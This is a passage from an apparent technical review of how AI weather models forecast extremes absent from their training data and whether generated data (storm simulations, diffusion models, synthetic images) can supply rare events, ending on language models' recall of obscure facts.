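The forecasts differed in the strength of the Category 5 storms. In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. In an article for *SIAM News*, Sun and colleagues give the storm's ERA5 pressure as 960 hPa. Almost all the forecasts from the full models and the random controls took Lee below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, staying above 980 hPa for the whole five days.

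The other test storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then nearly stopped strengthening. When they began a day after the crossing, the models predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the range in their training data. A few individual forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The random controls did about as well as the full models, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure.

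The way the researchers removed the storms may explain part of the stall. Each training example required two later time steps, so they also had to remove the 12 hours before each fall below 988 hPa. As a result, the only storms near 988 hPa left in the training data were ones whose pressure stopped falling before it crossed that threshold.

Suppose storms at 990 hPa have an average pressure of 987 hPa six hours later, with a standard deviation of 3 hPa. The ones that stay above 988 hPa average about 990 hPa. A model trained only on those would learn that storms at 990 hPa stop strengthening, even though their pressure actually falls by 3 hPa on average. In a short record, the strongest storms could have grown stronger but happened not to, so the cut-off is less sharp. The experiment is therefore probably a harsher test than a naturally rare storm would be. Any filter that removes cases based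 on their outcomes could create the same bias.

### Why Pacific storms helped and mid-latitude storms didn't

Even the training data without strong tropical storms contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. These examples didn't help the model forecast strong tropical storms. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the storms work. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts across the atmosphere. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls, while in the mid-latitudes low pressure often occurs with light winds. A model that forecasts from the whole state of the atmosphere can't simply apply what it has learned about low pressure in mid-latitude storms to tropical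 cyclones.

Strong storms in another ocean helped much more. Whether the models were trained without western Pacific or North Atlantic storms, they predicted strengthening for every test storm in the ocean left out. Many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without that ocean's storms did about as well as the full models. This surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a model could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places.

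These models were still less accurate overall than the full ones, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. That explanation is plausible for the western Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the storms removed in the global version, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. Some of what a model learns about strong storms may therefore be specific to one ocean. But the supporting information from Sun and colleagues lists only four North Atlantic test storms, too few to be sure.

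Another possible explanation for the global failure is that the model hadn't learned the physics of strong storms. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push from the circular motion and the Earth's rotation.

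Sun and colleagues found that forecasts from both the full models and those trained without strong storms broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The full models still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, so training the other models to maintain the balance might not have fixed their forecasts. Reweighting those models' training data wouldn't have worked, because it had no strong tropical storms left in it.

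The experiment tested only one model on one type of extreme. The researchers chose that model partly because training it took little compute. They expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but they didn't test any.

### Records broken in 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues used naturally occurring extremes instead. For each place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later values that broke those records. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

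Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all of them. But on the record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model for heat, cold and wind at almost all ranges, with the largest gap in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, mainly because their forecasts weren't extreme enough. HRES's errors grew much less, and hardly at all for cold records. The AI models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues compare this behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

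But these records are a weaker test of extrapolation than they seem. A record for March can be cooler than an ordinary July day in the same place, and a record in London might be unremarkable in Madrid. So many of the events fell within the range of temperatures and winds in the models' training data, unlike the Category 5 storms in the deletion experiment. Unfamiliar values may explain some of the errors, but another explanation applies even to familiar values.

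### How squared error shrinks extremes

Developers usually train AI models that give a single forecast to minimise squared error, which rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and will bring winds of 40 metres per second to the town it hits while the other has winds of 10. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 1,800 if it is wrong, or 900 on average. A forecast of 25 for both towns always has a total squared error of 450. The model therefore learns to forecast 25 for both towns, although one will have winds of 40 and the other 10.

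*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of forecasting models supported by the World Meteorological Organization, describes the same incentive. A misplaced storm counts as an error both where the model put it and where it occurred, so smoothing out hard-to-place features lowers the total error.

This effect alone can produce a reversal like the one Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose a physics-based forecast X and the actual outcome Y both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of ρ. The forecast based on X with the smallest average squared error is ρX. Among cases with the outcome y,

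average of X = ρy, and average of ρX = ρ²y

The physics-based forecast therefore falls short by (1 − ρ)y on average, and the squared-error forecast by (1 − ρ²)y. If ρ is 0.9, these shortfalls are 10% and 19% of the outcome. The table gives each forecast's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error).

| Cases | Physics-based forecast, X | Squared-error forecast, 0.9X |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.447 | 0.436 |
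| Outcome of 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Outcome of 4 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Outcome of 6 | 0.74 | 1.21 |

Nothing in this example is missing from the training data. The squared-error forecast is slightly better overall but much worse on extremes, and its shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome. It contains the same information as the other forecast, since dividing it by 0.9 gives X.

Real AI models may also have an extrapolation problem, but the pattern Zhang and colleagues found isn't enough to establish one. Shrinkage would explain why the AI models usually came out ahead once Biegert and colleagues corrected for it. Biegert and colleagues also found that GraphCast's corrected accuracy on extremes was closely related to the actual accuracy of GenCast, a model that produces probabilities directly.

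Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, give a more general version of the argument. Let δ be the amount by which an event exceeds the largest value in the training data. Near that value, they approximate both the model's forecast and the correct forecast by straight lines. Squared-error training pulls the forecast towards the average, so its line rises less steeply, and

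bias ≈ −αδ

where α is the difference between the two slopes. An α of 0.3 means that each further degree beyond the training maximum adds about 0.3 degrees to the underestimate.

Garg and colleagues measured similar slopes for ten AI models during two heatwaves and two cold outbreaks. In forecasts made five days ahead, the slopes for heat reached at most about 0.28, while those for cold ranged from about 0.34 to 0.56. AIFS, an AI model from ECMWF, had a slope of almost zero in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave but 0.44 in both cold outbreaks. They suggest that the training data contain too few examples of the conditions that cause extreme cold.

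The heatwave analysis included every place where the temperature was more than two standard deviations above normal. Decades of weather data contain many such days, so the slopes mostly measure how much the models underpredict extremes they did train on. Sun and colleagues likewise found that even the full version of FourCastNet consistently underpredicted Category 5 storms.

But squared error can't be the only cause. FourCastNet 3, which was trained with a score for probability forecasts, had a slope above 0.55 in the 2021 Texas freeze, among the steepest. Part of every slope also comes from the forecaster's dilemma, because the researchers chose cases by their outcomes.

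### Forecasts that give probabilities

An ensemble forecast consists of many possible versions of the coming weather, called members. The share of members that break a record is the forecast chance of a record. Each member doesn't have to be an average, so an ensemble can avoid much of the smoothing. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. In October 2026, two studies tested this on the weather of 2022.

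*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast and FGN, two ensemble models from Google DeepMind, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN. Three days ahead, FGN scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a record would occur, and GenCast scored 21% better.

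A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's complete misses to 9–16%, about the same as FGN's. But the correction improved the three-day score by only 14%, so the AI models still had an advantage.

Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES had much smaller errors on records than the average of ECMWF's ensemble. Both come from the same physics-based model, so the physics can't explain the difference. Averaging probably explains much of it, although HRES also had a finer resolution.

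The results depend heavily on which reference data the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022, and ECMWF's operational analysis (its estimate of current conditions, used to start forecasts) contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, but the results were mixed with ERA5. The AI ensembles also did better on data from 5,778 weather stations. Even so, about half the station records were hotter than any AI ensemble member predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

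*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the AI models' advantage lasts when an event breaks a record by a wide margin. The study tested four AI ensembles, including FGN and a small version of GenCast, on a coarser grid. It measured each margin in standard deviations of the local yearly extremes for that month. For heat forecast two days ahead, the AI models' tail scores were 18–34% better than those of the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it.

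That larger figure is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases broke a heat record by that much, and some may have come from the same heatwave. FGN's forecasts for those 28 cases were about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Its overall advantage came from raising fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. (Wessel and colleagues found that the same ensemble predicted heat records too rarely, but they used different reference data and a finer grid, and counted every record.)

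For cold, the improvement also held for the record-breaking events themselves. Among records broken by two standard deviations, FGN's average error score was 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble. For wind, one AI ensemble beat the physics-based one at every range and margin tested, but the small version of GenCast was consistently worse.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison between HRES and the three single-forecast AI models for 2020. Changing only the dataset used to measure the errors could reverse the ranking for temperature records. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with every combination of reference data. The original finding about AI models therefore looks more robust for wind than for temperature.

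### Tropical cyclones in 2025

Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN and an operational version of GenCast on the tropical cyclones of 2025. For each storm, they turned the ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked the probability density at the storm's actual position. FGN beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast beat it on 78%. On average, FGN's score was equivalent to about 2.5 times as much probability density at the true position.

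Both AI models nevertheless underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate ranges, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. However, the AI models located the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

The training data may be partly responsible, because ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones. Developers had fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds, but the predicted strengths stayed closer to those in ERA5. If the models learned this error from ERA5, they lost part of the tail because the recorded winds were too weak, even though the storms were in their data.

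The models did keep the relationship between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. This is consistent with the finding that FourCastNet breaks a physical balance, because two quantities can be strongly correlated without satisfying the equation that links them.

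The study included only storms that became hurricanes or typhoons, so it can't show how often the models predict storms that never form. It also doesn't test extrapolation the way the deletion experiment does, because the models had trained on many strong tropical cyclones.

### The Dubai rain of 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm dropped 259.5 millimetres of rain on one place in the United Arab Emirates in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport had 144 millimetres, about a year and a half's worth.

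*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined three AI models' forecasts of the storm. The rainfall was about twice the highest amount for the region in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS still forecast it up to eight days ahead, while FuXi predicted too little rain.

The researchers attribute the success to "translocation", in which a model learns from similar events in other parts of the world. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, likewise points out that an event unprecedented in one place can have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data.

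This matches FourCastNet's partial success with storms from another ocean. But Dubai is a single event, and FuXi's forecast suggests that similar events in the training data aren't enough for some models.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest difference is whether the training data contained a similar kind of event, of similar strength, anywhere in the world.

| Test | Similar events in the training data | Result |
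|---|---|---|
| Category 5 storms, after removing strong storms from all tropical oceans | None | Accurate paths, but strength far too low |
| Category 5 storms, after removing strong storms from one ocean | In other oceans | Partial success |
| Dubai rain in 2024 | In other regions | Good forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS, too little rain from FuXi |
| Heat records in 2022 | Probably, for many of them | AI ensembles usually better than the physics-based one |
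| Tropical cyclones in 2025 | Yes | Accurate positions, but peak winds too weak |

The first test was the only one that removed all comparable events and the only one in which a model failed almost completely. The good results in the other rows therefore do not contradict the failure to extrapolate. They show that a local record is often a poor guide to what a global model could have learned.

Success also depends on which part of an extreme the model has to predict. A cyclone's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, and those aren't rare. FourCastNet could therefore predict the paths of Category 5 storms without training on any storm above Category 2, but a storm's strength depends on processes inside it that the model had no examples of.

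Some forecasters deliberately divide the work this way, using an AI model for the large-scale weather and a physics-based model for the extreme rain. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes work by Xu and colleagues on the North China floods of July 2023. They used forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model, to set the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model. This gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the conditions came from a conventional global model.

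When the training data include comparable events, a model's remaining errors are mostly in the predicted size of the extreme, and ensembles or statistical corrections can reduce them. Neither method has been shown to predict an extreme when the training data contain nothing comparable. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extremes from the data and retrain the models, but the ensemble studies used models trained on the full record. It is still unknown whether an AI ensemble trained without strong storms would have forecast any realistic chance of Hurricane Lee reaching Category 5.

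## Can generated data supply rare events instead of removing them?

Generated data can supply rare events if the generator has information about them that the recorded rare cases lack. This information can come from physical laws built into a simulator, from similar events, from an assumption about the shape of the tail, or from a person who specifies the case. A method that has only the recorded rare cases can give them more weight, but it can't produce a new kind of event.

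### Copying and blending rare cases

Oversampling repeats rare examples in the training data. Repeating an example 50 times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of 50, so oversampling, like reweighting, fails when the data contain no examples of a group. Repetition also makes the examples easier for a model to memorise. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) warns that repeating the few recorded dangerous traffic situations too often easily leads to overfitting, where a model does well on those examples and badly on new ones.

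Interpolation blends rare examples instead of copying them. The best-known version, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), takes a rare example x and one of its nearest rare neighbours x′ and creates

new example = x + u(x′ − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two largest floods on record reached 5 and 6 metres, their blends all lie between 5 and 6 metres, and no amount of blending produces a flood of 7. Blending can also create cases that don't exist, since halfway between two rare diseases there may be no disease at all.

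Rebalancing also distorts a model's probabilities. Suppose one case in 1,000 is rare, and a developer copies the rare cases until they make up half the data. This multiplies the odds of a rare case by 999. If the trained model gives a new case a 90% chance of being rare (odds of 9 to 1), the true odds are 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%. A developer who knows the original proportions can correct for this.

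A test on stock prices suggests that a generative model trained on the same records may add little more. Zhao and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 15-minute price histories of five heavily traded Nasdaq securities from November 2019. They used 1,000 generated histories to estimate how much 65 trading strategies would lose in the worst 5% of cases, and compared the estimates with real prices from the first week of December. The average error was 22.3% with one saved version of the model and 10.6% when they pooled samples from 20 saved versions.

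That is a large improvement, but calculating the same risk measures directly from past losses gave an error of 11.4%. The gap between 10.6% and 11.4% is smaller than the variation between runs, so the pooled generator did about as well as the historical record. The test week also came immediately after the training month, so the test couldn't show whether the generator would account for a crash unlike anything in its data.

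### Searching a weather model for an extreme storm

A simulator based on physical laws can produce events that nobody has recorded. Running a weather simulator at random is inefficient because most runs give ordinary weather. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for extremes directly, using NeuralGCM, a weather model that solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere and adds corrections learned from past weather.

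They started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022, and looked for a small change to the initial weather that would turn it into something like Hurricane Sandy. In 2012 Sandy made an unusual westward turn and struck the East Coast of the United States. The search minimises

loss = (h − g)² + a × (mean squared change to the initial temperatures) + b × (mean squared change during the first hour)

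Here h is the forecast height of a constant-pressure surface at a point near Sandy's landfall, and g is a very low target for that height. The height is lower in a stronger storm. The second term keeps the initial weather close to what occurred, and the third discourages unbalanced starting conditions that would break up immediately.

NeuralGCM is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each initial value would affect the loss. The search changes all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, runs the forecast again, and repeats this 1,000 times.

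After two simulated days, the altered Fiona was off the mid-Atlantic coast with a central pressure of 919 hPa. Without the changes, the model put it near Nova Scotia at 976 hPa. Sandy's lowest pressure was 940 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of a similar size, and none came close to the storm that the search had found. The same settings worked for four other hurricanes:

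| Storm | Initial pressure, original → altered (hPa) | Final pressure, original → altered (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 987 → 979 | 976 → 919 |
| Lee (2023) | 982 → 981 | 985 → 929 |
| Humberto (2019) | 1000 → 1000 | 984 → 936 |
| Maria (2017) | 987 → 987 | 989 → 930 |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 965 → 961 | 986 → 922 |

Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around Hurricane Fiona. When Hakim and Agrawal kept only those changes, the final pressure was still 954 hPa. When they kept only the changes to the hurricane itself, Fiona followed nearly its original path. The search had shifted a dip in the jet stream so that the dip merged with the hurricane.

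The storm's strength depends partly on an arbitrary choice, the size of the penalty on initial changes. Making the penalty five times larger gave 940 hPa, and removing it gave 896 hPa. To check plausibility, Hakim and Agrawal compared the air in the jet-stream dip with weather-balloon records from two stations in Virginia. The air was about as cold as the coldest readings there for that time of year since the 1960s, so the storm is near the limit of what the record supports. The method does not estimate the storm's probability.

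The model's grid cells are also about 300 kilometres wide, far too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona had a pressure of 930–935 hPa during those two days, while the unaltered simulation never fell below 976 hPa. Versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids produced similar altered storms, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa, but they don't fully resolve the core either.

Hakim and Agrawal suggest adding such storms to the training data of AI weather models, though they haven't tested this. It might help a model that fails to forecast Category 5 storms after being trained without strong ones. They also describe work by Whittaker and Di Luca, who applied the same kind of search to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and found a version 3.7°C hotter than the hottest of 75 ordinary simulations.

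### Building new storms from similar ones

Flood engineers have long filled gaps in local records with data from elsewhere. In stochastic storm transposition, they take real storms from the surrounding region and move them over the place they are studying. This lets them include storms that place has never had, but only ones that have already happened elsewhere in the region.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, StormGen, to create new storms. They found 389 storms in ten years of hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas and trained on 268 of them. StormGen normally takes the first six hours of a storm's rainfall and a description of the desired storm, including its duration, total rainfall and highest rainfall rate. It then generates all the remaining hours together.

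To test it on extremes, they withheld all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, 11 of the 32 versions (34.4%) came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. For a storm that lasted 40 hours and peaked at 80 millimetres an hour, a version would have to last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 64 to 100 millimetres an hour. The share didn't fall systematically for the most severe storms.

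This result is better than the failure on Category 5 storms would suggest, but the task was easier. For each withheld storm, StormGen received the real opening rainfall and a request for an extreme storm. The request used a general description drawn from the training data, without the withheld storm's duration or peak. A forecasting model isn't told that a storm will become extreme, and predicting this is a large part of its job. Tsao and colleagues also excluded storms by their combination of duration and peak, so the training data may still have included long storms with lower peaks and short storms with high ones. StormGen may therefore have only had to combine familiar durations and peaks, which is easier than generating longer storms or higher peaks than it had seen.

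In a separate comparison, Tsao and colleagues assembled catalogues of 6,000 storms and checked how many of the most severe 2% of recorded storms had a close match in each. StormGen's catalogue matched about 45%, an equally large catalogue of recorded storms matched 33%, and relocated storms matched 3%. Because the uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, Tsao and colleagues claim only that StormGen equals a real catalogue. The archive holds only 389 storms, so many of the 6,000 recorded entries presumably come from the same storms, which makes the percentages less certain than they look.

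The 3% may understate how well transposition can work. The relocated storms kept only 7% of the recorded variation in rainfall at the finest scale, compared with 89% for StormGen. Moving a storm shouldn't blur it that much, so a better implementation might have matched more.

StormGen generated 64 versions of Hurricane Harvey from a single hour of rainfall. Their median rainfall over the next 24 hours in two Houston watersheds was 268 millimetres, compared with 168 millimetres in the reference data. StormGen's storms are generally longer and wetter than real ones.

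That is one reason why Tsao and colleagues count the generated storms as scenarios and not as extra years of record. Another reason is that even a perfect generator adds no years of observation. Suppose a ten-year record contains one catastrophic storm. The 95% confidence interval for how often such storms occur runs from about once in 400 years to more than once every two years. A thousand generated variations on that storm would not change that interval. An engineer who counted them as a thousand more storms would get a precise estimate that the record doesn't support.

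Scenarios are still useful for testing flood defences, because storms with the same total rainfall can have very different effects. Tsao and colleagues scaled every storm to 429 millimetres in 24 hours and ran it through a model of the two watersheds. The middle 80% of StormGen's storms produced peak flows from 3,655 to 9,029 cubic metres a second. The uniform storm, which engineers would normally design for, produced a peak of 4,642.

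The paper also reports that adding storms to a short catalogue helps it cover more of the floods that later storms would cause. In the detailed version of that experiment, coverage rose from 72.4% to 96.6% with 12 historical storms, but the added storms were altered copies of recorded rainfall, not StormGen's output. The result supports the general idea of adding synthetic storms but doesn't show how much StormGen would contribute.

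### Assuming the shape of the tail

Statisticians often extend a tail beyond the data by assuming a formula for it. Extreme value theory provides one, the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far values go beyond a high threshold μ. As Gu and colleagues explain, it has a scale σ and a shape ξ. In this formula, the chance that a value above μ also exceeds x is

(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

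A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum, and as ξ approaches zero the tail becomes exponential. The table shows how much the tail depends on ξ when μ is 100 millimetres of rain and σ is 30.

| Rainfall | Chance of exceeding it, ξ = 0 | Chance of exceeding it, ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 1 in 28 | 1 in 13 |
| 400 mm | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 243 |

A record with 50 days above the threshold would contain about two days above 200 millimetres in the first case and four in the second, a difference hardly large enough to tell the cases apart. Yet the estimates for 400 millimetres differ by a factor of 90. Where there are no data, the formula's estimates are only as accurate as the assumed shape.

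Some generators build in this assumption. Gu and colleagues describe ExGAN, which fits a generalised Pareto tail to a measure of how extreme each example is, then generates examples as rare as the user requests.

Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, changed the noise instead. A Lipschitz network can't turn Gaussian noise into a heavy-tailed output, so they replaced the Gaussian noise in a diffusion model with noise from a Student t distribution. An ordinary diffusion model trains on examples with added noise σz, where z is Gaussian and σ sets the noise level. Their version adds

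σz/√κ

where κ is a random number that averages 1. (It is a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom, divided by ν.) When κ happens to be small, the noise is very large, and this is what makes the tail heavy. Generation also starts from Student t noise. Converting an existing program can take as few as two lines of code, and a smaller ν gives a heavier tail.

They tested it on US weather data by predicting two quantities an hour ahead. The tail mismatch in the table is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and generated values, computed in the tails. Lower values are better throughout the table.

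| Noise | Liquid water in the air: typical error | Liquid water: tail mismatch | Vertical wind: typical error | Vertical wind: tail mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.473 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.345 |
| Student t, ν = 5 | 4.361 | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.323 |
| Student t, ν = 3 | 4.526 | 0.419 | 0.734 | 0.111 |

With ν = 3, the tails fit much better, but the typical error rose by about 1% for liquid water and 11% for wind. A developer who chose by typical error would have kept the Gaussian version for wind.

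The user has to choose ν, and Pandey and colleagues found that different quantities need different values of ν. They also measured values individually, so their results can't show whether a generated extreme has a realistic pattern across the map. Heavier-tailed noise makes large outputs possible, but the model still has to learn from the data what a large storm looks like.

Later methods loosen some of these restrictions. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) points out that the Student t versions work only if ν is above 2, where the variance is finite. It gets heavy tails by randomising the time over which noise builds up. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) starts from the output of an already trained model and adjusts it towards the heavy-tailed target.

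### Letting a person specify the case

Rare categories have no numerical tail to extend, so someone has to specify the missing case. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for trucks carrying large trees. From behind, the branches hide nearly the whole truck, so a car's object detector may not recognise it. The researchers knew of fewer than five video clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

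M4World generates video from all the cameras around a car, and matching laser scans. A user can specify each object's position, size and category, and supply a picture and a written description. Cheng and colleagues adapted the generator to tree-carrying trucks using the few real clips, then produced 500 ten-second clips of the trucks in different scenes. They trained a detector on these clips and 50,000 real ones.

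Trained on 50,000 real clips without the synthetic ones, the detector found 1.0% of the trucks in the test set. With the synthetic clips, which made up only 1% of the data, it found 69.7%. Its score on ordinary objects hardly changed, going from 66.7% to 66.8%.

The test set had 99 labelled boxes, so the detector went from finding one to finding 69. These trucks are so rare in the recordings that the boxes probably show only a few different ones. Cheng and colleagues also didn't try repeating the few real clips, so some of the gain might have come from oversampling alone. Repeated clips wouldn't have shown the trucks in new scenes, though.

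Others start from ordinary recordings. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, adds a dangerous interaction, and generates an example of how to avoid the collision. But *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a generator steered towards danger can produce scenes that are physically impossible or whose drivers behave unrealistically. Better results on such scenes may not make a car safer.

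A person can also supply a long list of cases. *SynthCLIP* (Hammoud, Itani and colleagues, 2024) started with over 500,000 concepts from Wikipedia and a dictionary database. A language model wrote captions for each concept, and an image generator made images from the captions. Without the list, the language model would have kept writing about common subjects. The researchers also selected captions in a way that favoured rare concepts.

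The list increased variety, but the images were less useful than real ones. A CLIP model trained on 8.8 million synthetic pairs classified 18.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly without further training, compared with 33.6% for a model trained on 8.8 million real pairs. With 30 million synthetic pairs, accuracy rose to 30.5%. At matching captions to images, the model trained on the larger synthetic set did slightly better than the one trained on real pairs, averaging 61.7% against 58.9%. The image generator dates from 2022, and a current one would probably do better, but naming a concept still helps only if the generator can depict it.

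### When does training on synthetic data work?

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study a classifier that chooses between two labels. They assume that the synthetic labels follow the same rule as the real ones, so only the mix of cases differs. Whether training on synthetic data works then depends on how far the synthetic cases overlap with the real ones.

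In the best situation, every real case is also possible in the synthetic data, and the density ratio (its real probability divided by its synthetic probability) never exceeds some number B. Excess error is the error beyond the lowest achievable. Since each case counts at most B times as much in the real data,

excess error on real data ≤ B × excess error on synthetic data

In the earlier example, a rare group makes up 0.1% of the training data and 5% of cases in use, so B would be at least 50. More synthetic data lowers both errors. Odunlami and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for cases where the ratio has no maximum but its average square is finite. If the model can represent the true rule, halving this weaker bound takes 256 times as much data, compared with 16 times when the ratio has a maximum.

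If the synthetic data miss part of the real distribution, training does not control what a flexible model does there. If they miss all of it, a classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic cases and wrong on almost every real one. This can happen even when the two kinds of data look nearly identical. Suppose every synthetic measurement is a whole number and every real one is a whole number plus 0.01. A sufficiently flexible classifier could apply the right rule to whole numbers and the opposite rule to everything else, and no test on synthetic data would detect the error.

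Odunlami and colleagues built such a classifier for photographs. They took 10,400 ImageNet pictures of big cats and bears, had a model caption them, and used four modern image generators to produce 32,200 synthetic counterparts. They trained the classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. Another network could tell real images from synthetic ones almost perfectly, which suggests the two sets overlap very little.

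This happened because of the reversed labels, and ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When the researchers trained 90 different networks on synthetic images alone, the ones that did better on synthetic test images generally did better on real ones too. For one generator, error on synthetic images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real images.

A limit on how fast a classifier's output can change helps to explain why training can work without overlap. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a case, positive for one label and negative for the other, and let f*(x) be the corresponding score under the true rule. If their slopes never exceed L and L*, neither score can change sign within a distance of

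r = smaller of |f(x)|/L and |f*(x)|/L*

If the classifier labels a synthetic case x correctly, it also labels every real case within distance r of x correctly. With scores of 2 and 3 and slope limits of 4 and 10, r is 0.3. The excess error on real data is at most the chance that a real case falls outside all of these neighbourhoods.

Synthetic images of trucks can therefore help with real trucks that look similar, even if none match exactly. The guarantee doesn't cover a kind of event that nobody thought to simulate, because it falls outside every neighbourhood.

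Odunlami and colleagues recommend generating far more synthetic examples than would be needed with real data, and always testing on real data. Real test cases of rare events are the hardest to get, but a few can be enough to detect a large effect. If the 99 truck boxes were independent, the margin of error around 69.7% would be about 9 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish it from 1%.

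## Have today's language models lost rare knowledge to synthetic text?

Tests of recall for obscure facts show no general loss so far. Open models released in mid-2026 recalled about as many of these facts as models of the same size released in late 2023, although synthetic text had become common in training data in the meantime. But the tests cover few languages and subjects, and a model trained only on synthetic text can lack whatever its developers left out of the source material.

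Rare facts are fragile even without synthetic text, because a language model learns a fact more reliably the more often it appears in training. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant entity. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined this effect with that of model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used an automated checker to score the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

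score = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19

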